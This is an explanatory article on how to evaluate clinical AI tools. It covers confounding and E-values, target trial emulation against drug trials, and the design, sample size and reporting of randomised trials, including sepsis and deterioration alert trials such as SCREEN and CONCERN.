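The correction lowered both figures by about 9%. That brought the estimate for the combined outcome close to the trial's result but left the estimate for deaths well above it, probably because the control outcome could not detect all the confounding that affected deaths. A simpler comparison of people who had ever used the drug with people who never had counted users' time before starting the drug as time on it, and appeared to show that the drug cut deaths by 42%.

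Another approach is to ask how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. Suppose the factor multiplies the risk of death by a and is b times as common in one group as in the other. The largest false risk ratio it can create is ab ÷ (a + b − 1). VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value, which is the size that a and b must both reach, if they are equal, to account for the whole observed risk ratio (RR):

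E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a protective effect, researchers first invert the risk ratio. The 18.7% relative reduction in the TREWS study is a risk ratio of 0.813, and 1 ÷ 0.813 = 1.23, so the E-value is 1.23 + √(1.23 × 0.23) = 1.76. An unrecorded factor could therefore explain the entire result if, beyond everything the researchers had adjusted for, it raised the risk of death 1.76 times and was 1.76 times as common among patients whose clinicians responded late. The end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect was a 9.4% reduction, which gives an E-value of 1.44. A factor with both ratios at 1.44 could be enough to make the interval include no effect. After the developers adjusted for tests and fluids that doctors had ordered before the alert, the two E-values fall to 1.64 and 1.34.

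An E-value measures how much confounding it would take to explain a result, not how much there is. In the earlier example of a useless sepsis alert, unclear cases were twice as deadly as obvious ones and 2.3 times as common among patients with late responses. This alone created the whole apparent benefit, a risk ratio of 1.31 with an E-value of 1.94. The two associations need not be equal. For the original TREWS result, a factor only 1.3 times as common in one group would be enough if it multiplied the risk of death by about 5.3. Several weak factors can also add up, and the E-value does not cover immortal time bias or selection bias.

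*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming the unrecorded factors that might matter and comparing the E-value with the associations of measured factors. This is sensible but can be falsely reassuring if the measured factor is a rough marker of the real one. In the useless-alert example, obvious cases were 2.3 times as common in the prompt group, but blood cultures, the marker for them, were only 1.3 times as common. At the TREWS hospitals, doctors had ordered a blood culture before the alert 1.36 times as often for patients with prompt responses as for the others. That is well below the E-value of 1.76, but the groups could differ more in whatever the blood cultures stood for.

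### Digoxin

The Digitalis Investigation Group (DIG) trial offers a rare chance to compare an adjusted analysis with a randomised one in the same patients. It assigned 6,800 people with heart failure to the drug digoxin or a placebo. Of these, 44% had been taking digoxin before the trial, and chance decided whether they continued it. Aguirre Dávila (2025), in *Observational vs. randomized analyses of digoxin-mortality in the DIG trial*, gives the deaths in each group:

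| | Assigned to digoxin | Assigned to placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Taking digoxin before the trial | 596 of 1,498 (39.8%) | 611 of 1,519 (40.2%) |
| Not taking it before | 585 of 1,899 (30.8%) | 583 of 1,884 (30.9%) |
| All patients | 1,181 of 3,397 (34.8%) | 1,194 of 3,403 (35.1%) |

The two death rates in each row are almost identical, so digoxin had little or no effect on deaths. The death rate was about nine percentage points higher among patients who had used digoxin before the trial, whether they were then given digoxin or the placebo, because doctors had prescribed digoxin to sicker patients.

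Aguirre Dávila, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Observation versus randomization*, tried to remove this difference by adjustment. The hazard ratio for death among earlier digoxin users was 1.36 before adjustment and 1.21 after. In the full paper a year later, the adjusted figure was 1.22, so earlier users still looked 22% more likely to die at any given time. The full analysis adjusted for 29 characteristics, according to Boorsma, Rienstra and colleagues (2019), in *Residual confounding in observational studies*. That analysis also made digoxin appear to increase hospital stays for heart failure, although the randomised comparison showed that digoxin reduced them.

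The false result from the DIG data has an E-value of about 1.56, after the conversion used for hazard ratios when deaths are common. This is close to the 1.64 for TREWS after the extra adjustment. Confounding of that strength was present in the DIG data even though they came from a clinical trial, which recorded patients' condition more carefully than most hospitals do.

One might object that people who already take a drug differ from people about to start it, and that proper emulations exclude them. Boorsma and colleagues also note that the analysis did not use propensity scores, though they doubt this would have changed the result. Digoxin studies that used propensity scores came closer to the trial results but still differed from them. A 2015 review by Ziff and colleagues, described in *Failure of current digoxin monitoring for toxicity*, found pooled risk ratios for death of 1.76 without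 adjustment, 1.61 with ordinary adjustment, 1.18 with propensity score matching and 0.99 in randomised trials.

### Drug trials repeated with insurance claims

RCT-DUPLICATE, an FDA-funded project, tested emulation by using US insurance claims to copy 30 completed drug trials and two that were still running (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). The researchers picked trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce. They compared people who were just starting each drug, matched them on more than 100 characteristics, and registered every protocol before looking at outcomes.

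| Measure of agreement with the trials | All 32 | 16 closer emulations | 16 looser emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion on statistical significance, in full or in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

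The results of both unfinished trials later agreed with the emulations, and the researchers could not have steered towards those results because nobody knew them yet. The researchers separated the closer emulations from the looser ones only after the main analysis, so the gap between those columns is weaker evidence.

The looser emulations often measured a different effect from the trial. Some lung disease trials made patients stop their usual medicine when they were randomised, which rarely happens in ordinary care. In one of these, IMPACT, the treatment reduced the main outcome by 15%, while the estimate from claims data was a 13% increase. Three trials started heart drugs in hospital, where claims do not record medicines, so the emulations began at discharge and missed the early benefit. This problem should be smaller for hospital alerts, because hospital records give the time of almost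 everything.

Unrecorded differences between patients also mattered. Three emulations compared an expensive diabetes drug with a cheaper class of drugs, and the researchers expected bias because claims data contain little information about income. One of the emulated trials, SAVOR-TIMI, found no effect (hazard ratio 1.00), but its emulation suggested a 19% benefit.

Two-thirds of the trials in RCT-DUPLICATE compared two active treatments. Patients who start either of two similar drugs tend to be alike, and a doctor's choice between the drugs may have little to do with how ill they are. Whether a doctor answers an alert depends much more on the patient's condition, so observational studies of clinical AI will probably agree with trials less closely than the studies in RCT-DUPLICATE did.

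### Four methods on British records

*Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder comparison, between starting a drug and not starting it. The researchers used British general practice records, linked to hospital and death records, of patients whose hearts pump weakly. Beta-blockers reduce deaths in such patients, and digoxin has no effect on deaths. The researchers began a new emulated trial every month for five years, with time zero properly aligned, and followed patients for two years.

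They then adjusted for differences between patients in four ways. Three used 39 patient characteristics: propensity score matching, inverse probability weighting and targeted maximum likelihood estimation, a doubly robust method. The fourth used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on each patient's whole coded history.

| Relative effect on deaths (95% interval) | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
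|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 0.69 (0.54 to 0.88) | 0.99 (0.91 to 1.07) |
| No adjustment | 1.13 (1.06 to 1.21) | 2.05 (1.92 to 2.20) |
| Propensity score matching | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.13) | 1.29 (1.17 to 1.43) |
| Inverse probability weighting | 1.18 (1.08 to 1.28) | 2.30 (2.04 to 2.60) |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.11) | 1.28 (1.25 to 1.30) |
| Deep learning | 1.16 (1.03 to 1.28) | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.59) |

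None of the four methods found that beta-blockers reduce deaths, and all four wrongly suggested that digoxin increases them. Most of the intervals are narrow, so a reader without the trial results would have had little reason to doubt the estimates. The shared digoxin error shows that agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right when they all use the same records.

Fan and colleagues then simulated treatments and deaths for the same patients, using five recorded illnesses as the only confounders and a true effect of 0.61. The unadjusted estimate was 1.20, but the four methods gave between 0.61 and 0.66. When the researchers left two of the illnesses off the list, the estimate rose to 0.78 with weighting and 0.75 with targeted maximum likelihood. The deep-learning estimate stayed at 0.64, because the omitted illnesses were still in the patient histories the model used. This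 helps when researchers forget to list a factor. But as Shishir Rao, one of the senior researchers, said in a statement from the Nuffield Department of Women's & Reproductive Health, computation cannot recover information that was never recorded. In the real data, a standard grade of how much heart failure limits a patient was missing for over 95% of patients.

Other researchers have had more success in matching trial results for beta-blockers. *Association is not causation*, a review of heart failure studies, found that 16 of 18 non-randomised analyses agreed with the trials. Confounding may explain some of this agreement. If doctors hesitated to give beta-blockers to their frailest patients, it would have pushed the results in the same direction as the drugs' real benefit.

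### Which reasons for using AI are in the records

How far to trust an adjusted analysis of clinical AI depends mainly on why some patients got the AI-assisted care and others did not.

| Reason a clinician uses or ignores the tool | Is it in the records? |
|---|---|
| The hospital has the software at only some sites | Yes |
| Vital signs, laboratory results, age, other illnesses | Mostly |
| Time of day, ward, number of patients per nurse | Usually |
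| Which clinician was on duty | Usually, from log-ins |
| The clinician already suspected the illness | Only through traces such as test orders |
| The patient looked worse than the numbers suggested | Rarely, and then in free-text notes |
| The clinician was tired or distracted | No |

Unlike with drugs, researchers know exactly why a patient got an alert, because the software follows a fixed rule and logs the score behind each alert. But every patient above the threshold gets an alert and nobody below it does, so researchers can compare similar patients with and without alerts only near the threshold. Clinicians' responses to alerts vary much more among similar patients, but they depend on the reasons in the lower rows of the table.

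An adjusted comparison of prompt and late responses is therefore weak evidence that an alert saves lives. The TREWS result, a reduction of 15% to 19%, is only a little larger than the error that remained in the DIG analysis after adjusting for 29 characteristics, and Fan and colleagues found errors larger than either. The TREWS result is still a good reason to run a trial.

A comparison between similar hospitals deserves more trust if a licence or an installation schedule determined which of them had the software, since the decision was not about individual patients. A comparison of two rival alerts also deserves more trust, because it resembles the drug comparisons that RCT-DUPLICATE reproduced best. Differences between the hospitals can still make the results misleading.

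Before they look at any data on deaths, researchers can also strengthen their case by registering the protocol, choosing negative controls, and checking whether the same method, applied to the same hospital's records, reproduces the result of a known trial. A hospital could fill one of the gaps in the table by asking doctors, before showing them an alert, how likely they think sepsis is. This would take a few seconds per patient and record the factor at the centre of the TREWS dispute.

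## Designing a randomised trial of clinical AI

If patients are assigned to AI-assisted care at random, unrecorded factors such as a doctor's suspicion of sepsis can differ between the groups only by luck. But poor design choices can still hide a real benefit or produce a false one.

### What to randomise

Researchers can randomise individual patients, alerts, clinicians, wards or whole hospitals. Randomising patients usually requires the smallest trial, and it works well when using the AI for one patient doesn't affect the care of others. For example, software that measures a tumour on one patient's scan doesn't help the radiologist assess the next patient's tumour.

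Other tools change how clinicians work. If an assistant keeps reminding a doctor to ask about pregnancy before she prescribes a certain drug, she will soon ask every patient, including those in the control group. Trialists call this contamination. Control patients then get better care than they would have had without the AI, so the trial underestimates the tool's effect. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, control participants may also use AI without permission. If a control doctor uses a chatbot on her phone, for example, the trial compares the hospital's assistant with whatever doctors already use.

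The usual remedy is to randomise a unit large enough to contain the spread.

| Unit | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Software that reads one patient's scan | Clinicians apply what they learn to control patients |
| Alert | Outcomes within hours, such as whether a doctor reviews the patient | One patient can have both shown and hidden alerts, so researchers can't link a later death to either |
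| Clinician | An assistant that one clinician uses during a visit | Patients may see several clinicians, who also talk to each other |
| Ward | Alerts that a team of nurses answers together | Wards take different kinds of patients |
| Hospital | Alerts to a response team that covers the whole building | Chance rarely balances a handful of hospitals |

Trials of alerts can usefully randomise each patient when the first alert goes off and keep that patient in the same group afterwards. In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of every 1,000 ward patients die without the alert. The software flags 250 of the 1,000, of whom 35 die without the alert and 25 with it. A trial of all ward patients has to detect a fall from 5% to 4%, which takes about 6,700 patients per group. A trial of flagged patients has to detect a fall from 14% to 10%, which takes about 1,030 per group, or 2,060 patients from about 8,200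 admissions. The smaller trial can't detect harm to the 750 patients who aren't flagged, such as a patient whom a nurse checks less often because no alert has gone off. It also leaves the same nurses caring for both groups.

### Silent mode as the control

The software can also run silently in the control group, recording alerts without showing them to staff, so that the only difference between the groups is whether staff see the alerts. Researchers can then check that the groups had similar risks at the start, measure the software's accuracy in the control group, and identify which control patients would have triggered an alert and when.

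Comparing only flagged patients is more likely to mislead when researchers randomise wards, because nurses on alert wards may check patients more often and so add milder cases to the flagged group. The main analysis should therefore include all admitted patients.

Some clinicians object that the software may flag a control patient who then dies because nobody saw the warning. The defence is that nobody knows at the start whether warnings help, since they also bring false alarms and unnecessary treatment. This defence is weaker if earlier trials have already found a benefit. An independent committee can review deaths during the trial and stop it if one group is clearly doing better.

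Silent mode is harder to arrange for an assistant that answers questions, because clinicians in the control group don't ask it any. Researchers can instead run the model on the notes after each visit and record the advice it would have given.

### Parallel, stepped-wedge and alternating trials

In a parallel trial, some wards have the alert throughout and the others never do. Both groups go through the same flu season, so a difference between them can't be due to the time of year. The main difficulty is that wards differ. With only ten wards, chance may put the three with the frailest patients in the same group. Researchers can reduce this risk by pairing similar wards and randomising within each pair.

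In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the tool and gets it at a randomly assigned time. SCREEN, a trial of a sepsis alert, used this design, and the Maryland trial of sepsis and deterioration scores also introduces the scores at every site in random order. In the example below, four groups of wards get an alert that has no effect, while mortality falls by 0.1 percentage points a quarter for other reasons.

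| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | off | on | on | on | on |
| Group B | off | off | on | on | on |
| Group C | off | off | off | on | on |
| Group D | off | off | off | off | on |
| Mortality in all groups | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.6% |

The "on" quarters mostly come late and the "off" quarters mostly early. Average mortality is 4.7% with the alert and 4.9% without it, so a simple comparison makes the alert look beneficial when it has no effect. Comparing groups within the same quarter gives the correct difference of zero. But this is impossible in quarters 1 and 5, when every group is in the same state, and quarters 2 and 4 each have only one group on one side of the comparison.

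Researchers therefore rely on a statistical model to separate the alert's effect from other changes over time. The usual model assumes that outcomes change over time in the same way on all wards and that the alert has its full effect at once. The first assumption fails if a pandemic hits medical wards harder than surgical ones, and the second fails if nurses take months to get used to the alert. Long trials also give the vendor more time to update the software.

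Managers like the stepped-wedge design because every ward ends up with the tool. That is an advantage only if the tool works, and a hospital running a parallel trial can do the same by giving the control wards the tool at the end.

In an alternating trial, each ward switches between having the tool and not having it, perhaps every month, in random order. Each ward acts as its own control, so lasting differences between wards matter much less and the trial needs fewer wards. The weakness is carry-over between periods. During months without the software, doctors still use what they learned from it, which makes the benefit look smaller. Nurses who have come to rely on an alert may also check patients less carefully in those months, which makes the benefit look larger. The design suits tools whose effect stops when they are switched off, such as software that moves urgent scans to the top of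 a radiologist's list.

### What the comparison answers

The control group determines which question a trial can answer. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, sorted 86 trials by comparison:

| Comparison | Trials | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician with AI against clinician alone | 58 | Should clinicians have this tool? |
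| AI system against routine care | 20 | Should the hospital replace its present arrangements with this system? |
| AI alone against clinician | 8 | Can the software do this task without a clinician? |

None of the trials compared a clinician with AI to the AI alone. That comparison would show whether the clinician's review adds anything, which matters more as models become more accurate. A third group could instead use a hand-calculated warning score, because a hospital that already uses one needs to know whether the AI does better.

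Researchers also have to decide whether to offer a tool or enforce its use. A trial that lets clinicians ignore the tool estimates what a hospital would gain by buying it. A trial that requires clinicians to read each recommendation and record a response comes closer to measuring the tool's effect under ideal use. That effect may be larger, but a hospital that doesn't enforce use won't get it. Enforcement can also do harm if it takes time away from other patients.

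If a trial finds no effect on patients, researchers should be able to tell why. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) recommends stating in advance how the tool should help patients and measuring that step directly. For a ward alert, researchers could measure the time until a doctor examines the patient.

### Bias after randomisation

Randomisation protects the comparison only if researchers analyse patients in the groups they were assigned to, as an intention-to-treat analysis does. If a patient moves from a control ward to an alert ward, the analysis usually still counts them in the control group.

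Researchers testing AI have an extra temptation to drop patients, because the software can't process every scan. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, distinguish scans that fail a quality check before randomisation, which can keep a patient out of the trial, from scans that fail afterwards. Dropping patients after randomisation can bias the result. In a hypothetical trial of a useless tool, with 1,000 patients per group, 50 people die in each group. Each group includes 50 patients whose scans are blurred because they are too ill to lie still, and ten of those 50 die. If researchers drop these patients from the AI group only, its death rate is 40 ÷ 950, or 4.2%, against 5.0% in the control group, so the tool appears to prevent about a sixth of deaths.

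Cluster-randomised trials, in which all the patients of a ward, clinic or clinician are randomised together, carry a further risk because staff often know their assignment before they decide which patients to enrol. In a hypothetical trial of an AI tool that has no effect, 8% of severe cases and 0.5% of mild cases have a bad outcome. Control clinics enrol 200 severe and 800 mild cases, and 20 of these 1,000 patients do badly, or 2.0%. Staff at the AI clinics are keen to try the software and invite more people with minor complaints, so they enrol 130 severe and 870 mild cases. About 15 of these patients do badly, or 1.5%, which is about a quarter lower than the rate in the control clinics.

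Researchers can avoid recruitment bias by enrolling patients before they randomise the clinics, or by using recruiters who don't know the assignment. If an ethics committee agrees, they can also include every eligible patient automatically from the records. A difference between the groups in the number of patients or how ill they are is a warning sign of this bias.

Clinicians can't use an alert without knowing they have it, so hardly any trial can hide the group assignment from them. Trials can usually hide it from the people who judge the outcomes. Doing so matters little for deaths but a great deal for outcomes that need judgement, such as whether a treatment failed. If reviewers read patients' notes, someone should first remove any text the AI wrote. Where possible, staff should also follow up both groups in the same way, because patients who get more phone calls have more chances to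 report a complication.

Extra sepsis diagnoses can distort results in the way described earlier, even in a randomised trial. Assessors can't prevent this, so researchers should still count deaths among all patients.

### How many patients

The number of patients needed in each group of a trial that randomises individuals is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

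Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with a bad outcome without and with the tool. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positive results, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800 per group

If researchers randomise clinicians instead, they need more patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, because one clinician is more careful than another or works in a poorer district. Ninety-one patients of one clinician therefore provide less information than 91 patients of 91 different clinicians. The intracluster correlation (ICC) is the share of all the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. With m patients per clinician, the trial grows by a factor called the design effect:

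design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 91 patients per clinician and an assumed intracluster correlation (ICC) of 0.01, clustering multiplies the required sample size by 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. The trial then needs about 20,500 patients, or 226 clinicians, per group. An ICC of 0.01 represents considerable variation between clinicians. If the average rate is 2%, their underlying rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

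The table keeps the relative reduction at a quarter and changes only how common the outcome is.

| Bad outcomes without and with the tool | Patients per group, randomising patients | Patients per group, randomising clinicians | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 15% | 900 | 1,700 | 19 |
| 2.0% and 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 | 226 |
| 0.2% and 0.15% | 109,700 | 208,400 | 2,291 |

If an outcome is one-tenth as common, a trial needs about ten times as many patients or more to study it. Few patients die in primary care, so trials there tend to use a more common outcome, such as failure of the first treatment. The ICC is often below 0.01 for rare outcomes, which would make the last row less extreme.

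Researchers often have to guess the ICC. In the middle row, an ICC of 0.001 would lower the required sample to about 11,800 patients per group, and an ICC of 0.05 would raise it to about 59,400. A trial that assumed 0.01 when the true value was 0.05 would have much less than an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

Adding patients to each cluster reduces the number of clusters needed, but never below n × ICC per group, which here is 108. With 1,000 patients per ward, a parallel trial would need 119 wards and almost 119,000 patients per group. At the same ICC, a parallel trial that randomised 20 hospitals would have too few clusters even if it enrolled millions of patients.

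These drawbacks of randomising clinicians may lead researchers to randomise patients instead and accept some contamination. If control patients got 40% of the tool's benefit, their rate of bad outcomes would be 1.8% instead of 2.0%, and the trial would need about 28,300 patients per group, compared with 20,500 if it randomised clinicians. The two designs need equal numbers when control patients get a little under 30% of the benefit. Even then, contamination would make the trial underestimate the tool's effect, and a larger sample wouldn't remove that bias.

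Low use also increases the number of patients needed. If clinicians consult the tool for only half of their patients, and only those patients benefit, the fall from 2.0% to 1.5% becomes a fall from 2.0% to 1.75%. Detecting it takes about 46,200 patients per group before allowing for clustering. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% on false positives for new causal claims, which would raise the original 10,800 patients per group to about 18,300.

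### Better, or no worse

All these calculations are for superiority trials, which test whether the new approach is better. This is the right test when the AI is added to existing care, because a hospital has little reason to pay for an alert and train nurses to respond to it if patients do no better.

When AI replaces part of existing care, showing that patients do no worse can be enough, because the change may have other benefits. For example, if software could read half of a clinic's scans, radiologists would have more time for other patients. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new approach is worse by no more than a margin set in advance. Five of the 86 trials in the review by Han and colleagues used this design. In a Canadian trial of brachytherapy, a treatment that places radiation sources inside the body, AI-generated plans were non-inferior and much quicker to prepare, according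 to *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026). The trial had 41 patients, enough to compare treatment plans but far too few to show whether cancer returned equally often.

The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable. With a usual rate of 2.0% and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, researchers accept up to five extra bad outcomes per 1,000 patients in return for the AI's other advantages. The trial then needs about 12,300 patients per group if the two approaches are equally good. Doubling the margin cuts that to about 3,100, but the AI could pass even if it caused nearly 50% more bad outcomes.

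The result depends on the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference. If the margin is 0.5 points, an interval from 0.3 points lower to 0.4 points higher meets it, but one from 0.2 lower to 0.7 higher doesn't. An interval from 0.1 to 0.4 points higher also meets the margin, although it shows that patients did worse with the AI.

A superiority trial that finds no significant difference does not show that the two approaches are equivalent. If four of 180 patients die in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates runs from about three percentage points lower with AI to three points higher, so the data are consistent with the AI more than doubling the death rate.

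Low use of the tool usually makes success harder in a superiority trial, but in a non-inferiority trial analysed by intention to treat, it can make success easier by making the groups more alike. Suppose a tool raises bad outcomes from 2.0% to 2.8% when clinicians follow it, but they follow it for only a quarter of patients. The difference between the groups shrinks to 0.2 points, and a trial of 12,300 per group would have more than a one in three chance of finding this harmful tool non-inferior. If clinicians always followed it, that chance would be close to zero. Researchers should therefore also estimate the effect of following the tool.

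### What trial reports should contain

CONSORT is a checklist of what every report of a randomised trial should contain. CONSORT-AI (Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items for trials of AI, chosen by a vote among an international group of clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, patients, regulators and others. CONSORT-AI covers reporting, so a badly designed trial can satisfy every item. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since updated the general checklist.

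Researchers should state which version of the software they used, whether earlier studies used the same one, and whether it changed during the trial. Otherwise, a hospital can't tell whether it is buying the version that helped patients. They should also describe what data the software needed, what happened when the data were poor or missing, what training users had, and how the output was supposed to change care. If a score above 80% was meant to lead to surgery, the report should give the threshold and any departures from it.

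Researchers should explain how they looked for the software's errors and what they found, or why they did not look. A trial can show an average benefit even if the software repeatedly misjudges one group of patients. In a ward trial, researchers could review every death that the software failed to predict and check whether the misses were more common on one ward or among one group of patients.

The group left out systems that keep learning during use because it knew of no concrete examples in health care at the time. Many trials now test language models, which raise a related problem because a vendor may change or withdraw a model during the trial. Fixing the version avoids this, but the trial may then report on a model that clinicians no longer use.

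The newest count of such trials, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), found 74 reports of 73 randomised trials of generative AI, which produces text or images, published up to early April 2026. Two of the reports appeared in 2023, eight in 2024, 39 in 2025 and 25 in just over three months of 2026. Only nine cited CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for trials of AI.

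| What CONSORT-AI asks for | Reports that gave it in full |
|---|---|
| The software's output | 95% |
| How the output contributed to decisions | 51% |
| Whether and how others can get the software or its code | 42% |
| Errors, and how the researchers looked for them | 36% |
| How people handled the input data, and the skill they needed | 34% |
| The software's version, and any changes to it | 23% |
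| How the researchers obtained and selected the input data | 12% |
| What they did about poor or missing data | 0% |

The scoring was strict, because a report had to satisfy every part of an item to get credit. A report that named the model but did not state whether it had changed during the trial got no credit for the version item. Some items fit language models badly. CONSORT-AI was designed with data such as scans and laboratory results in mind, while a chatbot's input is whatever the user types. No item covers the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model, and only 27% of the reports included it.

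### How actual trials measure up

The review by Han and colleagues covers trials published between 2018 and November 2023, so it is mainly useful as history. Of the 86 trials, 70 (81%) had a favourable result on their primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance. But 46 trials (54%) had a primary endpoint about diagnosis, such as how many polyps a doctor found. Only 15 (17%) had one about patients' symptoms or behaviour, such as pain after surgery or attendance at a referral appointment. Fifty-four trials (63%) took place at a single centre. Four research groups or companies ran 24 of the 37 trials in gastroenterology, the specialty with the most trials.

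The median trial had 359 patients, or about 180 per group. For an outcome that affects 20% of patients, a trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the AI cut the rate by more than half. If the outcome affected 2%, the expected number of cases in the control group would be three or four, and the result would usually not be statistically significant even if the AI prevented every case in its group. Trials this small can show that AI helps doctors find more polyps, but rarely whether it reduces deaths.

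Later reviews have found similar problems, though they cover different kinds of AI and so can't show a trend. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (2026) covers 31 randomised trials. More than two-thirds had positive results, mostly on intermediate process measures, and about a quarter were at low risk of bias. Ko and colleagues found that trials of generative AI had a median of 100 participants. Seventeen of the 74 reports used written cases or standardised scenarios instead of ordinary patient care, and only 14 tested support for clinical decisions.

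*The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (Zah, Grbic and colleagues, 2026) covers 84 trials that measured patient outcomes of AI-based digital health tools. Not all of them were randomised. Many concerned diabetes, pain or mental health, and patients often used the tools themselves. Only 35% of the trials measured quality of life and 21% measured safety. In 39%, the researchers did not report a calculation of how many patients they needed.

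Published trials may also be an unrepresentative sample. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) followed up 74 randomised trials registered on a US government website and completed before 2021. Researchers had made results public for 27 of them (36.5%) within three years. The true share may be higher, because the search relied mainly on registration numbers and could miss papers that left them out. The problem is older than medical AI. A 2003 study of a Spanish hospital, cited by Maru and colleagues, found that researchers had published 31% of clinical trials within three years.

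Missing results bias the evidence most if unfavourable ones are more likely to go missing. Suppose researchers complete 100 trials and half have favourable results. If they publish 30 of the 50 favourable trials and seven of the other 50, then 37% of the trials are published and 81% of those are favourable. Maru and colleagues found the same disclosure rate, and Han and colleagues found the same success rate. A success rate of 81% in journals is compatible with a true rate of 50%. The matching figures don't prove that favourable trials were published more often, since the two reviews covered different trials and nobody knows the unpublished results.

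## Randomised trials of hospital alerts and risk scores

Four trials of hospital alerts enrolled thousands of patients and counted deaths, which few trials of AI have done. Two tested machine learning. CONCERN, in the United States, tested a score based on how nurses chart their patients, and a trial in Taiwan tested software that reads electrocardiograms. The other two tested alerts that follow fixed rules. SCREEN, in Saudi Arabia, tested a sepsis alert, and a US trial tested an alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden drop in how well the kidneys filter blood. These two alerts aren't clinical AI, but AI alerts also rely on nurses and doctors to act on them.

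| Trial | Unit of randomisation | Patients or admissions | Deaths with the alert | Deaths without it | Effect on deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | 45 wards, by start date | 60,055 | 3.2% in hospital by day 90 | 3.1% | Relative risk 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) after adjustment |
| CONCERN | 74 hospital units | 60,893 | 0.55% in hospital | 0.95% | Hazard ratio 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) after adjustment |
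| Electrocardiogram alert | Patients | 15,965 | 3.6% within 90 days | 4.3% | Hazard ratio 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Kidney-injury alert | Patients | 6,030 | 8.9% within 14 days | 8.9% | Difference −0.3 points (−1.7 to 1.1) |

### A sepsis alert in Saudi Arabia

SCREEN ran in five hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. Its alert used qSOFA, a score a nurse can work out by hand, with one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. When a patient scored two points within 12 hours, a message in the electronic record and on the charge nurse's handheld device prompted the nurse to notify a doctor and the doctor to check for sepsis. As Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021) explain in *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the hospitals also trained staff and gave ward managers a dashboard of response times, with targets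 of 15 minutes for nurses and 30 for doctors. On wards still waiting to start using the alert, it ran without notifying staff.

According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, 937 of 29,442 patients died with the visible alert and 961 of 30,613 died without it. The unadjusted difference is 0.0 percentage points (interval −0.2 to 0.3). After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert, or one death prevented for every 206 patients.

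The two results differ because of when the patients were in hospital. As in any stepped-wedge trial, most of the months with the alert came late, and in this trial the pandemic began partway through. In the alert group 11.8% of patients had Covid-19 on admission, against 5.2% in the silent group, and more of them had weakened immune systems. If 12% of Covid-19 patients and 2.7% of the others would die without any alert, the death rate would be 3.2% in the silent group and 3.8% in the alert group. An alert that cut everyone's risk by 15% would lower the alert group's rate to 3.2%, so the crude rates would match.

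An alert with no effect could also produce the same crude rates. If hospitals got better at treating Covid-19, and only 7% of the later Covid-19 patients would have died with or without the alert, the alert group's death rate would be 3.2%. In a model that assumed Covid-19 was equally deadly throughout, this improvement would look like an effect of the alert. Arabi and colleagues planned to adjust for the hospital and for whether a ward was handling Covid-19 cases, and to treat differences between periods as random variation. The usual stepped-wedge model has a separate term for each calendar period, which corrects more fully for a trend that all wards share. They did write the plan before they saw the results, which counts in its favour.

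The size of the adjusted benefit is also hard to explain by the changes in treatment. One death prevented per 206 patients comes to about 143 deaths. Only 4,299 patients in the alert group triggered an alert, so if they received all the benefit, their death rate fell by 3.3 points. About 8% of such patients died in the hospitals' earlier records, so this would be a reduction of roughly 40%. Yet the differences in treatment were modest: 81% of these patients started new antibiotics during their stay, against 72% of those with silent alerts, and 14% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours, against 7%. Faster treatment of other patients may also have helped.

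Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* objects that the benefit is minuscule even if it is statistically significant, citing a crude reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or one death per 1,000 patients. But the crude death rate was slightly higher with the alert, so the crude figures show no benefit. The adjusted estimate of one death prevented per 206 patients would be a very good result for a pop-up message, so the disagreement should be about whether the adjustment is right.

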